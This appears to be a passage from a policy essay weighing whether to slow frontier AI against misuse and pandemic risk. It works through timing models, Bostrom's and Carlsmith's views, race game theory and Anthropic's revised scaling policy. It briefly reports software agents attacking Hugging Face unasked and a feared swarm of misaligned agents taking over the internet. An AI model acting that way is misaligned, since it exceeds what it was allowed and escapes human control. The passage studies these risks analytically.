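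When biologists first learned to cut and join genes in the 1970s, they declared a moratorium because they feared unforeseen harm to people and ecosystems. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, they concluded that the work was safe if they kept to carefully chosen genetic material that could not spread by itself. Esvelt thinks they were right. The pause covered a particular kind of experiment and answered a particular question, which would be harder to achieve with a general slowdown of AI.

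### Misuse in the 2026 calls to pace AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also judges a slowdown by how people would use the time. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says that proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend.

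Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* connected the September essay with growing fears of misuse. The essay appeared two days after Anthropic reported that people were using its Claude models for weapons development, cyber operations, surveillance and fraud. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI and wants progress slow enough for risk prevention in general to keep up. But he says he changed his mind because of two developments, neither of which was an act of misuse. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. The other is an incident in which OpenAI's software agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

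He does address biological weapons in his proposals for cooperation with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The ban is the least ambitious of the four, so governments could agree on it without slowing AI.

Slowing AI development to keep AI under control could also reduce misuse. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. A criminal who obtained a system with similar abilities might try to do the same on purpose. Delaying the capability would delay both dangers, unless attackers could get it from a developer that had not slowed down.

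When Amodei discusses misuse separately, he mostly proposes remedies other than slowing AI. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) covers his essay from that January, in which he worried that AI could guide almost anyone through making a biological weapon. He proposed training models never to help with this and adding filters that block dangerous output. On some models, the filters account for close to 5 per cent of what Anthropic spends on running those models. He also called for legislation, faster vaccine development and better protective equipment.

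He makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against malicious use. He wants companies to slow down but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his legislative proposals, which include independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. The testing and the power to block could prevent misuse directly, while the waiting period would do so only indirectly, by delaying later models.

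Anthropic's own delays seem to follow the same division. Common Dreams quotes Amodei as saying that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking commentary, Anthropic was also holding back new frontier releases until it got better at flagging misuse. If that is accurate, Anthropic responded to misuse in particular by slowing access.

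## The view that delay leaves the world exposed for longer

Many people who hope that superintelligence will end the danger from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other causes accept that it could also destroy humanity. If superintelligence would end these dangers, each year of delay is another year in which they could cause a disaster that it could have prevented. Whether this is a good reason to hurry depends on how the yearly risk of such a disaster compares with how much a year of delay would reduce the risk from AI.

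### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls transition risks in *The Precipice* (2020). A state risk accumulates as long as the world stays in a given condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses the example of asteroids. If nobody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, and its total does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The standard example is the first superintelligence, which might escape control soon after its launch. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), total risk would jump at that moment and then probably stop growing, because either the catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent all others.

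The argument for haste is that engineered pandemics are a state risk, meaning that the total risk grows the longer the world stays in a dangerous state. It makes sense to leave such a state as soon as possible. Waiting before the transition to superintelligence has no value in itself, but people can use the time to make the transition safer, while the pandemic risk keeps growing.

Neither label fits perfectly. The 2022 paper counts synthetic biology among the step risks because the danger comes with a new technology. But it adds that the technology might eventually let anyone cause an existential catastrophe, after which the danger would build up year after year. Part of the risk from loss of control also grows with time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of running the current one, which has more chances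 to act against its developers' intentions the longer it is in use. A slowdown spreads the same progress over more months, so it prolongs the danger of running models, and it makes training them safer only if people do useful safety research in the meantime.

### An estimate from 2015

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to quantify the argument in the 2015 post *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*. It drew on a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes, in which the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. The post spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safely developed AI would make those other risks negligible as soon as it arrived. On these assumptions, getting AI a year sooner would avoid about 0.16 percentage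 points of other risk.

Hurrying would make extinction more likely if each year saved raised the risk from AI by more than 0.16 percentage points. As an illustration, the author supposed that halving the AI risk, from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, would take another 20 years of safety research. Each lost year of research would then add 0.125 points to the risk, so hurrying would make extinction less likely. If the same research took only 15 years, each lost year would add 0.167 points, and hurrying would make extinction very slightly more likely. The author had little confidence in the survey's figures and concluded only that the net effect was unclear.

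Among other weaknesses of the model, the post notes that risks from future technologies will not arrive evenly over the century, which matters a great deal for misuse. If a dangerous technology is due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, developing AI a few years sooner does not reduce the risk from that technology, because AI would have come first anyway. Speeding up AI helps only against dangers that exist before superintelligence does. Engineered pandemics are the most plausible such danger, and the author thought advanced AI might reduce the danger from biological weapons much more than the danger from nuclear ones.

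### A simple model of how long to wait

The 2015 calculation compares one year's gain with one year's loss. A slightly richer model, of a kind that goes back to at least 2021, shows when waiting stops being worthwhile. In this model, h is the background risk, or the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than loss of control of AI, and p is the chance that launching a superintelligence now would lead to a loss of control. The model assumes that safety research reduces p at a rate g, so if g is 10 per cent, p falls by about a tenth of its current value each year.

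After a delay of T years, humanity comes through if no background catastrophe has happened during the wait and the launch then goes well. The chance of both is:

e^(−hT) × (1 − p)

where p is the AI risk that remains at the time of the launch.

Now consider waiting a little longer. Per year, the benefit is gp, the amount by which the AI risk falls. The cost is h(1 − p), because a background catastrophe makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. Waiting pays while gp is larger than h(1 − p). The two are equal when:

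p = h / (g + h)

Once the AI risk has fallen to this level, further delay lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Gan calls this comparison the safety-versus-exposure condition. The table applies it to an AI risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year. The figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on h.

| Background risk per year | AI risk at which waiting stops paying | Best delay | Chance of coming through if launched at once | Chance with the best delay |
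|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | About 30 years | 80% | 96% |
| 1% | 9.1% | About 8 years | 80% | 84% |
| 3% | 23.1% | None | 80% | 80% |

In the last row, the AI risk is already too low to justify waiting. With these starting figures, immediate launch is the best choice whenever the background risk is above 2.5 per cent a year.

A wrong estimate of h, the background risk, can lower humanity's chance of survival. If a government believes the risk is 0.1 per cent and waits 30 years, but the true figure is 1 per cent, the chance is only 73 per cent, which is worse than if it had launched at once. If the government makes the opposite mistake and waits 8 years instead of 30, the chance is 90 per cent instead of 96.

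The speed of safety research matters just as much. With a background risk of 1 per cent, no delay is worthwhile if the AI risk falls at only 1 per cent a year, because waiting would barely reduce it. If it falls at 50 per cent a year, the best delay is a little under five years, since the work is soon done. The best delay is longest when research is slow but still useful. In this model, a pause has no benefit if nobody makes AI safer during it.

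Nobody has measured g. Gan examines what this means for a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of losing control and to delay progress by no more than a year. The scenario uses judgement-based estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the chance of losing control is 75 per cent at full speed. A company can reduce this to 8 per cent by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then developing AI at the pace it would otherwise have followed. If safety research is not productive enough for this to work, the regulator has to break one of the two promises. The regulator also has to write the rules before knowing how productive safety research will be.

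### Which part of the background risk counts

The model assumes that a safe superintelligence would end all background risk. Suppose instead that it would cut the yearly risk from h₀ to h₁. Over a period of N years, with the launch after T years, the chance of avoiding every catastrophe is:

e^(−h₀T) × (1 − p) × e^(−h₁(N − T))

Rearranging this gives:

e^(−h₁N) × e^(−(h₀ − h₁)T) × (1 − p)

The first factor is the same whenever the launch happens, so it doesn't affect the best delay. The rest is the original formula with h₀ − h₁ in place of h. Only the part of the risk that superintelligence would remove counts against waiting. If the background risk is 1 per cent and superintelligence would lower it to 0.6 per cent, the figure to use is 0.4 per cent, and the best delay in the example rises from about 8 years to more than 16. If criminals could misuse the superintelligence itself, h₁ might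 be higher than h₀, which would make the risk of misuse a reason to wait.

Better defences also make waiting less risky. Suppose measures like those in Esvelt's plan, such as early detection of outbreaks and good respirators, cut the background risk from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent before any superintelligence exists. The best delay would then be about 23 years. Someone who wants to slow AI therefore has a reason to support pandemic defence beyond the lives it would save.

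The size of a catastrophe also matters, because the formula treats every background catastrophe as if it ended humanity's prospects completely. A 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills a tenth of the world's population therefore does not mean that h is 1 per cent. To somebody who counts expected deaths among people now alive, it is equivalent to a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. Somebody who cares mainly about the long-term future might count it for less, if the survivors would probably recover.

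Ord's estimates suggest that the familiar dangers contribute little to h on this strict definition. The 2022 paper reports that he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. The paper's own guess is that a year of alignment research would cut the AI risk by about one percentage point, from a starting level of 50 per cent. A year's delay would add only 0.0001 points of natural risk, so protection against asteroids is a very poor reason to rush towards superintelligence.

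*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that new technologies such as synthetic biology provide the strongest argument for haste, but also that people could use differential technological development against these dangers without hurrying superintelligence. It is uncertain whether governments can do this well enough, but the possibility that they can weakens the claim that only an early superintelligence could make the world safe.

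### Growth and the "time of perils"

The timing model keeps h constant until the launch, although new technology can raise or lower it. In an economic model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the yearly risk depend on the level of technology. They write the total risk over all time as:

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Each level adds its yearly risk, multiplied by the time spent there, to the total risk. Faster progress may raise the risk in the next few years, because the world reaches dangerous levels sooner, but still lower the total, because the world spends less time at each level. If the world stopped forever at a level with any yearly risk, catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually.

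Aschenbrenner had earlier argued that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but is not rich enough to spend much on safety. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible government spends more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in yearly risk an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea in economics that pollution first rises and then falls as a country grows richer. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

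This conclusion reverses if protection depends only on time and does not respond to technology. In one of their examples, technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while safety policy reduces the danger as (1 + t)^(−2), regardless of the level of technology. If k is below 1, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If faster growth raises k above 1, the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The last column of the earlier table on the pace of biological research is based on the same assumption about protection.

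If each discovery carries a fixed transition risk, the pace of discovery does not directly change the total transition risk. But if running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster growth adds risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the safest growth rate may then have an upper limit, although it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, they write that this rate "may easily be high".

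That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it barely applies to a delay of a few years in one field. The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner concerns a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technology speeds up together. A government that slows frontier AI can still pay for better vaccines and disease surveillance, so the danger can fall during the delay. Slowing AI would be more like slowing all technology if most progress in those fields came to depend on the most capable AI models.

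Wealth alone also may not bring safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, a commenter objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Aschenbrenner and Trammell allow in their 2024 abstract that sufficiently extreme policy failures could cancel the benefit of acceleration. An arms race in biological weapons or AI would be such a failure.

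### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what timing would be best for people alive today. This person-affecting standpoint gives no weight to future generations, so the main danger of delay is ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in surgery but is also in danger without it.

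His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if medicine from superintelligence gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On those assumptions, launching superintelligence at once increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everybody is below 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on how many years the medicine adds, and would be 33 per cent if it added only 20.

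When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, his formula is very close to the one above, with a yearly death risk of 2.5 per cent replacing h. For an AI risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years. In most of his cases, the best delay is less than a decade.

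Misuse contributes very little to these figures. A 1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills a tenth of humanity would add 0.1 percentage points to each person's yearly risk of death, which Bostrom already puts at 2.5 per cent. His conclusion is mostly about ageing and disease, so someone who wants to speed up AI because of engineered pandemics cannot rely on it without a separate estimate of that risk.

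Bostrom thinks a pause would help most once researchers have a system that is ready to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. He expects safety research to speed up greatly at that point, because researchers could test the actual system and use its abilities to help make it safe. The easiest gains would be gone after a year or so. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, in which the system is already available, the best pause is 1.3 years whether the initial AI risk is 20 or 50 per cent.

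Bostrom also considers what happens if the world becomes more dangerous just before AGI arrives. Specialised AI systems might spread the ability to make new and more lethal biological weapons, or raise international tensions enough to cause a major war. Near-AGI systems might also produce medical breakthroughs, but new treatments would take time to pass clinical trials and reach patients worldwide. He therefore thinks that a sudden change in the death rate at that point would more likely be an increase, which is a reason to keep the pause short.

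To show the effect, Bostrom doubles the yearly death risk to 5 per cent. In the same scenario, the best pause falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months if the initial AI risk is 20 per cent, but stays at 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. He calls the effect fairly modest. But doubling the death rate is an enormous change, equivalent to adding a one in four chance every year of an attack that kills a tenth of humanity. Even a large increase in the danger from biological weapons would therefore change his recommended pauses only slightly.

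Bostrom says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. One is that it could prolong exposure to existing AI systems that more advanced AI could have helped to counter. In a note to the online version, he says that he had also planned to study timing with the aim of reducing existential risk, but set this aside and may never do it. That analysis would be closer to what most people who fear engineered pandemics want to know.

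### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that ignoring future people would be a glaring moral omission when the whole future of humanity is at risk. But he accepts that a similar calculation applies to civilisation as to individuals, since civilisation also runs some risk of destruction every year. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent, after rounding Toby Ord's estimate of roughly 6 per cent over a century up to 10 per cent. For an individual's yearly risk of death he uses 0.75 per cent, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people.

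Carlsmith argues that even if superintelligence removed both risks completely, delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk of losing control by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for at least several years, though perhaps not for decades. The timing model supports the same conclusion. With an AI risk of 20 per cent and a background risk of 0.1 per cent, waiting is worthwhile if the AI risk falls by more than 0.08 percentage points in a year. In the worked example, it falls by about 2 points in the first year.

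Much of the case for a short delay in Bostrom's simple model comes from his assumption that people face a 2.5 per cent risk of death each year, rather than Carlsmith's 0.75 per cent. Carlsmith suspects that Bostrom's figure is too high, though he has not fully worked out why the two differ. A constant risk of 2.5 per cent does give people 40 more years on average, but it spreads the deaths too evenly. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the constant rate implies. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which supports Carlsmith. Putting 0.75 per cent into Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years, for an AI risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since people would grow older during the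 wait.

Carlsmith does not conclude that every pause is worthwhile. He criticises advocates who would restrain AI even if the risk of losing control were 1 per cent or less, or who would lift the restraint only after something like a formal safety proof. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent and a g of 10 per cent, waiting is no longer worth it once the AI risk falls to about 1 per cent, so he is right on these figures. He also stresses that his estimates are for an idealised slowdown that everybody observes and that ends at the right time. His worries about real slowdowns include the concentration of power that enforcing them might require.

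His background figure is also the least certain part of the argument, because it comes from one philosopher's estimate and AI may already be changing the risk. Carlsmith says his biggest doubt about whether a well-coordinated world would slow down for several years is that non-AI risk might rise a lot. He guesses that the first gains in safety would still outweigh this. He adds that the years after a safe superintelligence arrives might well remain dangerous, so haste could remove less of the background risk.

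Bostrom and Carlsmith both think that AI may make biological attacks easier, but they draw different lessons about when to pause. Bostrom would keep a late pause short. Carlsmith says the rising danger is a reason to pause earlier, if people pause at all, because the world would still be fairly safe while they waited. However, researchers may learn less from early systems than from the nearly finished ones that Bostrom wants them to study.

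Another invented example combines these considerations. Suppose again that the AI risk starts at 20 per cent, and that people can pause only once, for five years. If they pause early, the background risk during the pause is 0.1 per cent a year and the AI risk falls at 5 per cent a year. If they pause late, the background risk is 1 per cent a year because dangerous biological capabilities have spread, but the AI risk falls at 10 per cent a year. The chance of surviving both the pause and the launch is almost the same in each case, at 84.0 per cent with the early pause and 83.6 per cent with the late one. If the late background risk were 2 per cent a year, the late pause would give 79.5 per cent, slightly worse than the 80 per cent from not pausing at all.

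The early pause has this advantage only if it keeps the dangerous capabilities from spreading. If one country pauses while others develop and release them, the background risk rises to 1 per cent during the early pause too. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe then falls to 80.3 per cent, and the country gains almost nothing from waiting five years.

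## The view that fear of misuse speeds up the race and concentrates power

A country may gain almost nothing by pausing AI development while its rivals continue, and if it distrusts them, it may speed up instead. In 2023 simeon_c applied similar reasoning to AI companies. A developer that mainly fears misuse, and thinks it would use AGI more responsibly than its rivals, has a reason to build it first. Hurrying makes accidents, including a loss of control, more likely. The argument does not require bad intentions, and simeon_c takes no position on whether misuse or accidents are the greater danger.

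### Why a developer might race

Whoever controls AGI would have unprecedented control over everyone else, so a developer will want to keep it from people with bad aims. Weaker systems might also let many people make biological weapons or launch huge cyberattacks before a "defensive AGI" exists to stop them through worldwide deterrence and surveillance. Because users find ways around safeguards, a developer might prefer to advance quickly in private, releasing only what it needs to fund the work.

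A race leaves less time for safety. Companies choose the easiest fix that works, learn less about what happens inside their models, and test less for accidents. simeon_c thinks the lost time matters less for misuse, which a company can limit by restricting access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a different problem, a tension between alignment and misuse that could arise even with a single developer and no race.

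The case for hurrying depends on four premises:

1. Whoever builds AGI first will largely decide how people use it.
2. The developer is more trustworthy than whoever would otherwise be first.
3. The developer cannot get its rivals to slow down as well.
4. The misuse it prevents by being first outweighs the added risk of an accident.

Being first does not by itself stop others from building the same technology. If Toner is right about falling costs, terrorists will eventually get a model good enough for an attack, however responsible the first developer was. A lead prevents such attacks only if the leader uses it, for example by helping defenders prepare. Stopping every later developer would take something like the worldwide surveillance that simeon_c mentions, and the developer, or a government that took it over, could abuse that power. The premise that being first prevents misuse is more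 plausible if the feared misuse is a seizure of lasting power by a rival company or state, because a short lead might then decide who gets that power.

A developer's belief that it is the most responsible is a poor reason to race, since every developer can believe this and at most one can be right. If five companies race for this reason, the most responsible of them may be no more likely to win than before, and whichever wins will have had less time to make its system safe.

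Even a developer that is better than its rivals may lose more than it gains by hurrying. Suppose, with invented figures, that hurrying raises its chance of being first from 30 to 40 per cent, and that the risk of catastrophic misuse would be 20 percentage points higher if a rival won than if it did. Hurrying then cuts the misuse risk by 2 percentage points. If it also adds more than 2 points to the risk of an equally bad accident, the developer should not hurry, even by its own standards.

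### When mutual restraint is stable

Whether rivals would slow down too depends partly on what each side expects the other to do. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could rush to build superintelligence. One of them thinks the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, the country has a strong reason to rush as well, because winning would mean a lower risk of extinction and a world order it prefers. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent.

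How much the country fears its rival can change the answer. Let extinction be worth 0 to the country, a world that it leads 1, and a world that its rival leads v. Suppose mutual restraint leads to a world whose value is halfway between 1 and v, and that if both rush, each has an even chance of winning. These assumptions, which go beyond Carlsmith's example, make it possible to calculate the expected value of each choice.

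| Value of a rival-led world (v) | Rival rushes: rush | Rival rushes: hold back | Rival holds back: rush | Rival holds back: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as leading) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With v at 1 or 0.5, the country does best by copying its rival. If the rival has the same preferences, either mutual restraint or a race is stable once both sides expect it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. With v at 0, the country rushes whatever its rival does, although both would be better off holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only something outside the game, such as an enforceable treaty, can get both sides to hold back.

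The change comes when v falls below one ninth. Fear of what a rival would do with AI can therefore break an agreement that would otherwise hold, which supports simeon_c's argument. But this happens only if the country thinks a rival-led world would be nearly as bad as extinction.

Restraint is also worthwhile only if it makes AI much safer. If v is 0.5 and going slowly reduces the risk of extinction only to 40 per cent, holding back is worth 0.45 and the country does better by rushing. Beliefs about loss of control matter just as much. A government that puts the risk from rushing at 1 per cent would value a solo rush at 0.99. With v at 0.5, restraint could never be worth more than 0.75 to it, even if restraint removed the risk. Carlsmith recognises that such a government may not want an agreement. He still warns against assuming that a rival will rush, because in a stag hunt, acting on that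 assumption can lead the rival to rush too.

A company that fears its domestic competitors can also ask for a law that binds them all. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this. A regulator could require each company to make a convincing case for safety before taking a dangerous step, while the companies continued to compete and kept their secrets from one another. This is much harder between hostile countries, because no regulator is neutral. If the United States had to show its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, it would expect those methods to reach Chinese laboratories, where they might speed up a secret programme.

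### The power needed to enforce a limit

A treaty might stop a race, but somebody would have to enforce it. The online essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that an authority controlling the world's computing power could itself become a catastrophe. It would be powerful because it would need severe methods and would control such an important resource. Its leaders might use that power to create a permanent authoritarian society, which the author thinks could be worse than having no future at all. The author considers this outcome especially likely while many democracies are weakening.

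The essayist, who advised the American government on chip export controls, also rejects the comparison between AI chips and uranium, but for a different reason from Toner's. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor it without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have a great many legitimate uses. The essayist spent months looking for a way to detect only dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded there was probably none.

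This is a serious objection to controlling every AI chip, but it is weaker against rules for a few very large training runs. The essayist accepts some export controls and requirements for sellers to know their customers. The claim that strict control is probably more dangerous than the risks it would prevent is a personal judgement, with no estimate of either danger.

Carlsmith shares the concern but thinks it applies more to some ways of slowing AI than to others. A national regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. He worries more about merging all advanced development into one international project, or about one country using AI to gain military supremacy and impose a limit on everyone else. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a company or a government. He suggests dividing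 oversight among several bodies and giving their powers expiry dates, but still regards concentrated power as one of the main dangers of slowing AI.

People who fear misuse may end up asking for even more control than people who want a pause. The table compares a lasting ban on models that criminals could misuse with a pause of a few years.

| | Lasting ban on misusable models | Pause of a few years |
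|---|---|---|
| What inspectors look for | Any model above a fixed level of ability | Attempts to train models beyond the present frontier |
| Whom they watch | Large developers at first, and eventually anyone with modest hardware or a downloaded copy | Mainly chip makers and owners of large data centres |
| How the task changes | It grows every year as costs fall | It grows more slowly at first, because frontier training needs so many chips |
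| When the controls end | Never | When developers can show that the next step is safe |

The difference shrinks as a pause gets longer. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Such progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that helps with research could speed it up.

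Governments could prevent such catching up only by policing research into better algorithms, which is far easier to hide than a data centre. Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require much more frightening than controls on chips. He thinks that a large coalition could enforce a limit on computing power for at least a few years, but that a pause lasting decades may be impossible to sustain. The danger of an authority becoming too powerful is therefore a stronger argument against permanent restrictions, whether they target misuse or loss of control, than against a short pause.

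Several controls help both to slow AI development and to prevent misuse. Protecting model weights from theft keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and stops a rival from using it to overtake a developer that has paused. Tracking large shipments of chips makes it harder to train a forbidden frontier model or a copy of an existing dangerous one, although it does less to prevent copies as training gets cheaper. Filters that block questions about weapons reduce misuse but do little about a model that escapes control. Policing algorithm research to prolong a pause might also delay cheap, dangerous models, but it would restrict freedom more than the other controls.

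### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic resembles the developer in simeon_c's argument, since it expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce the risks from AI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards its models would need at each level of ability. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment.

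Anthropic said that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for, and it kept the passage in a later version.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of the change. It had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments and other companies to act. But its tests of biological knowledge could no longer show that the risk was low, nor could they show that it was high. American politics had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in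 which the research organisation RAND says that nobody can currently meet its strictest standard for protecting model weights.

Version 3.0 weakened a future protection against misuse as well as the promise to pause, so it did not simply favour preventing misuse over slowing down. Anthropic promises, whatever its competitors do, to maintain its existing protections against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons, including filters and checks on trusted users. For models that could help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than Covid, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more uses. Such models would probably also need tougher security against theft, which Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but does not promise.

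Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both limited to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. The second promise fits a stag hunt because Anthropic holds back if its competitors do.

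Earlier versions of the policy already contained some of the racing argument. Williams and Freund report that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with defence. The second version extended the exception to any rival about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 made this exception the general approach.

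This is evidence that distrust of rivals can weaken a commitment to slow down, but only weak evidence that fear of misuse in particular does so. Anthropic's explanation covers careless development of every kind, including development that could lead to a loss of control. Money is another possible motive. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that Anthropic's leaders stand to become extremely rich when the company goes public. A company worried about its revenue could give the same public reasons as one worried about reckless rivals.

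Other critics in the discussion say the change broke a promise on which people had based career decisions. One says they heard from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that he had written about escape clauses before and had always expected such policies to work mainly by influencing regulation. The critic answers that Anthropic should have said directly that the promise was conditional. Williams and Freund note that a footnote did contain the condition, but say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding.

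Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could trigger a pause. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use. But Williams and Freund argue that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, and might have pushed governments to solve the problem of competition. If Anthropic dropped the pledge because of competition, they say, it should campaign harder for regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company for its honesty but thinks it has basically given up hard limits on releasing models.

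In Carlsmith's game, a conditional promise can be more effective than an unconditional one because it gives rivals a reason to hold back. That works only if rivals can tell when the conditions apply. Anthropic itself judges the evidence about its competitors, and admits that it will often have too little information to be sure. An independent body that checked every company's safeguards would make the promise more useful.

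Giving up the pledge did not prevent Anthropic from slowing down. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and by September it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks while Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. A company that cared only about being first would be unlikely to delay training or call for a slowdown, though a leading developer risks very little by waiting six weeks.

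## Does defence against pandemics depend on frontier AI?

Delaying more capable AI harms defence against pandemics only to the extent that defenders need that AI. DNA screening, masks and vaccines existed before today's models. Some newer tools rely on specialised biological models trained on data such as protein shapes or genetic sequences. The best known, AlphaFold, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. General models such as GPT-5 or Claude may also help, because they can read the scientific literature, plan experiments and direct laboratory equipment.

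Even a very useful model may not make a defence available any sooner. If a vaccine factory takes two years to build, designing the vaccine a month sooner makes no difference until the factory is ready. So how much a pause in AI development would delay defences depends on which step takes the most time.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories order custom DNA online. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed how people might misuse the technology. By the mid-2000s, suppliers had software for voluntary screening.

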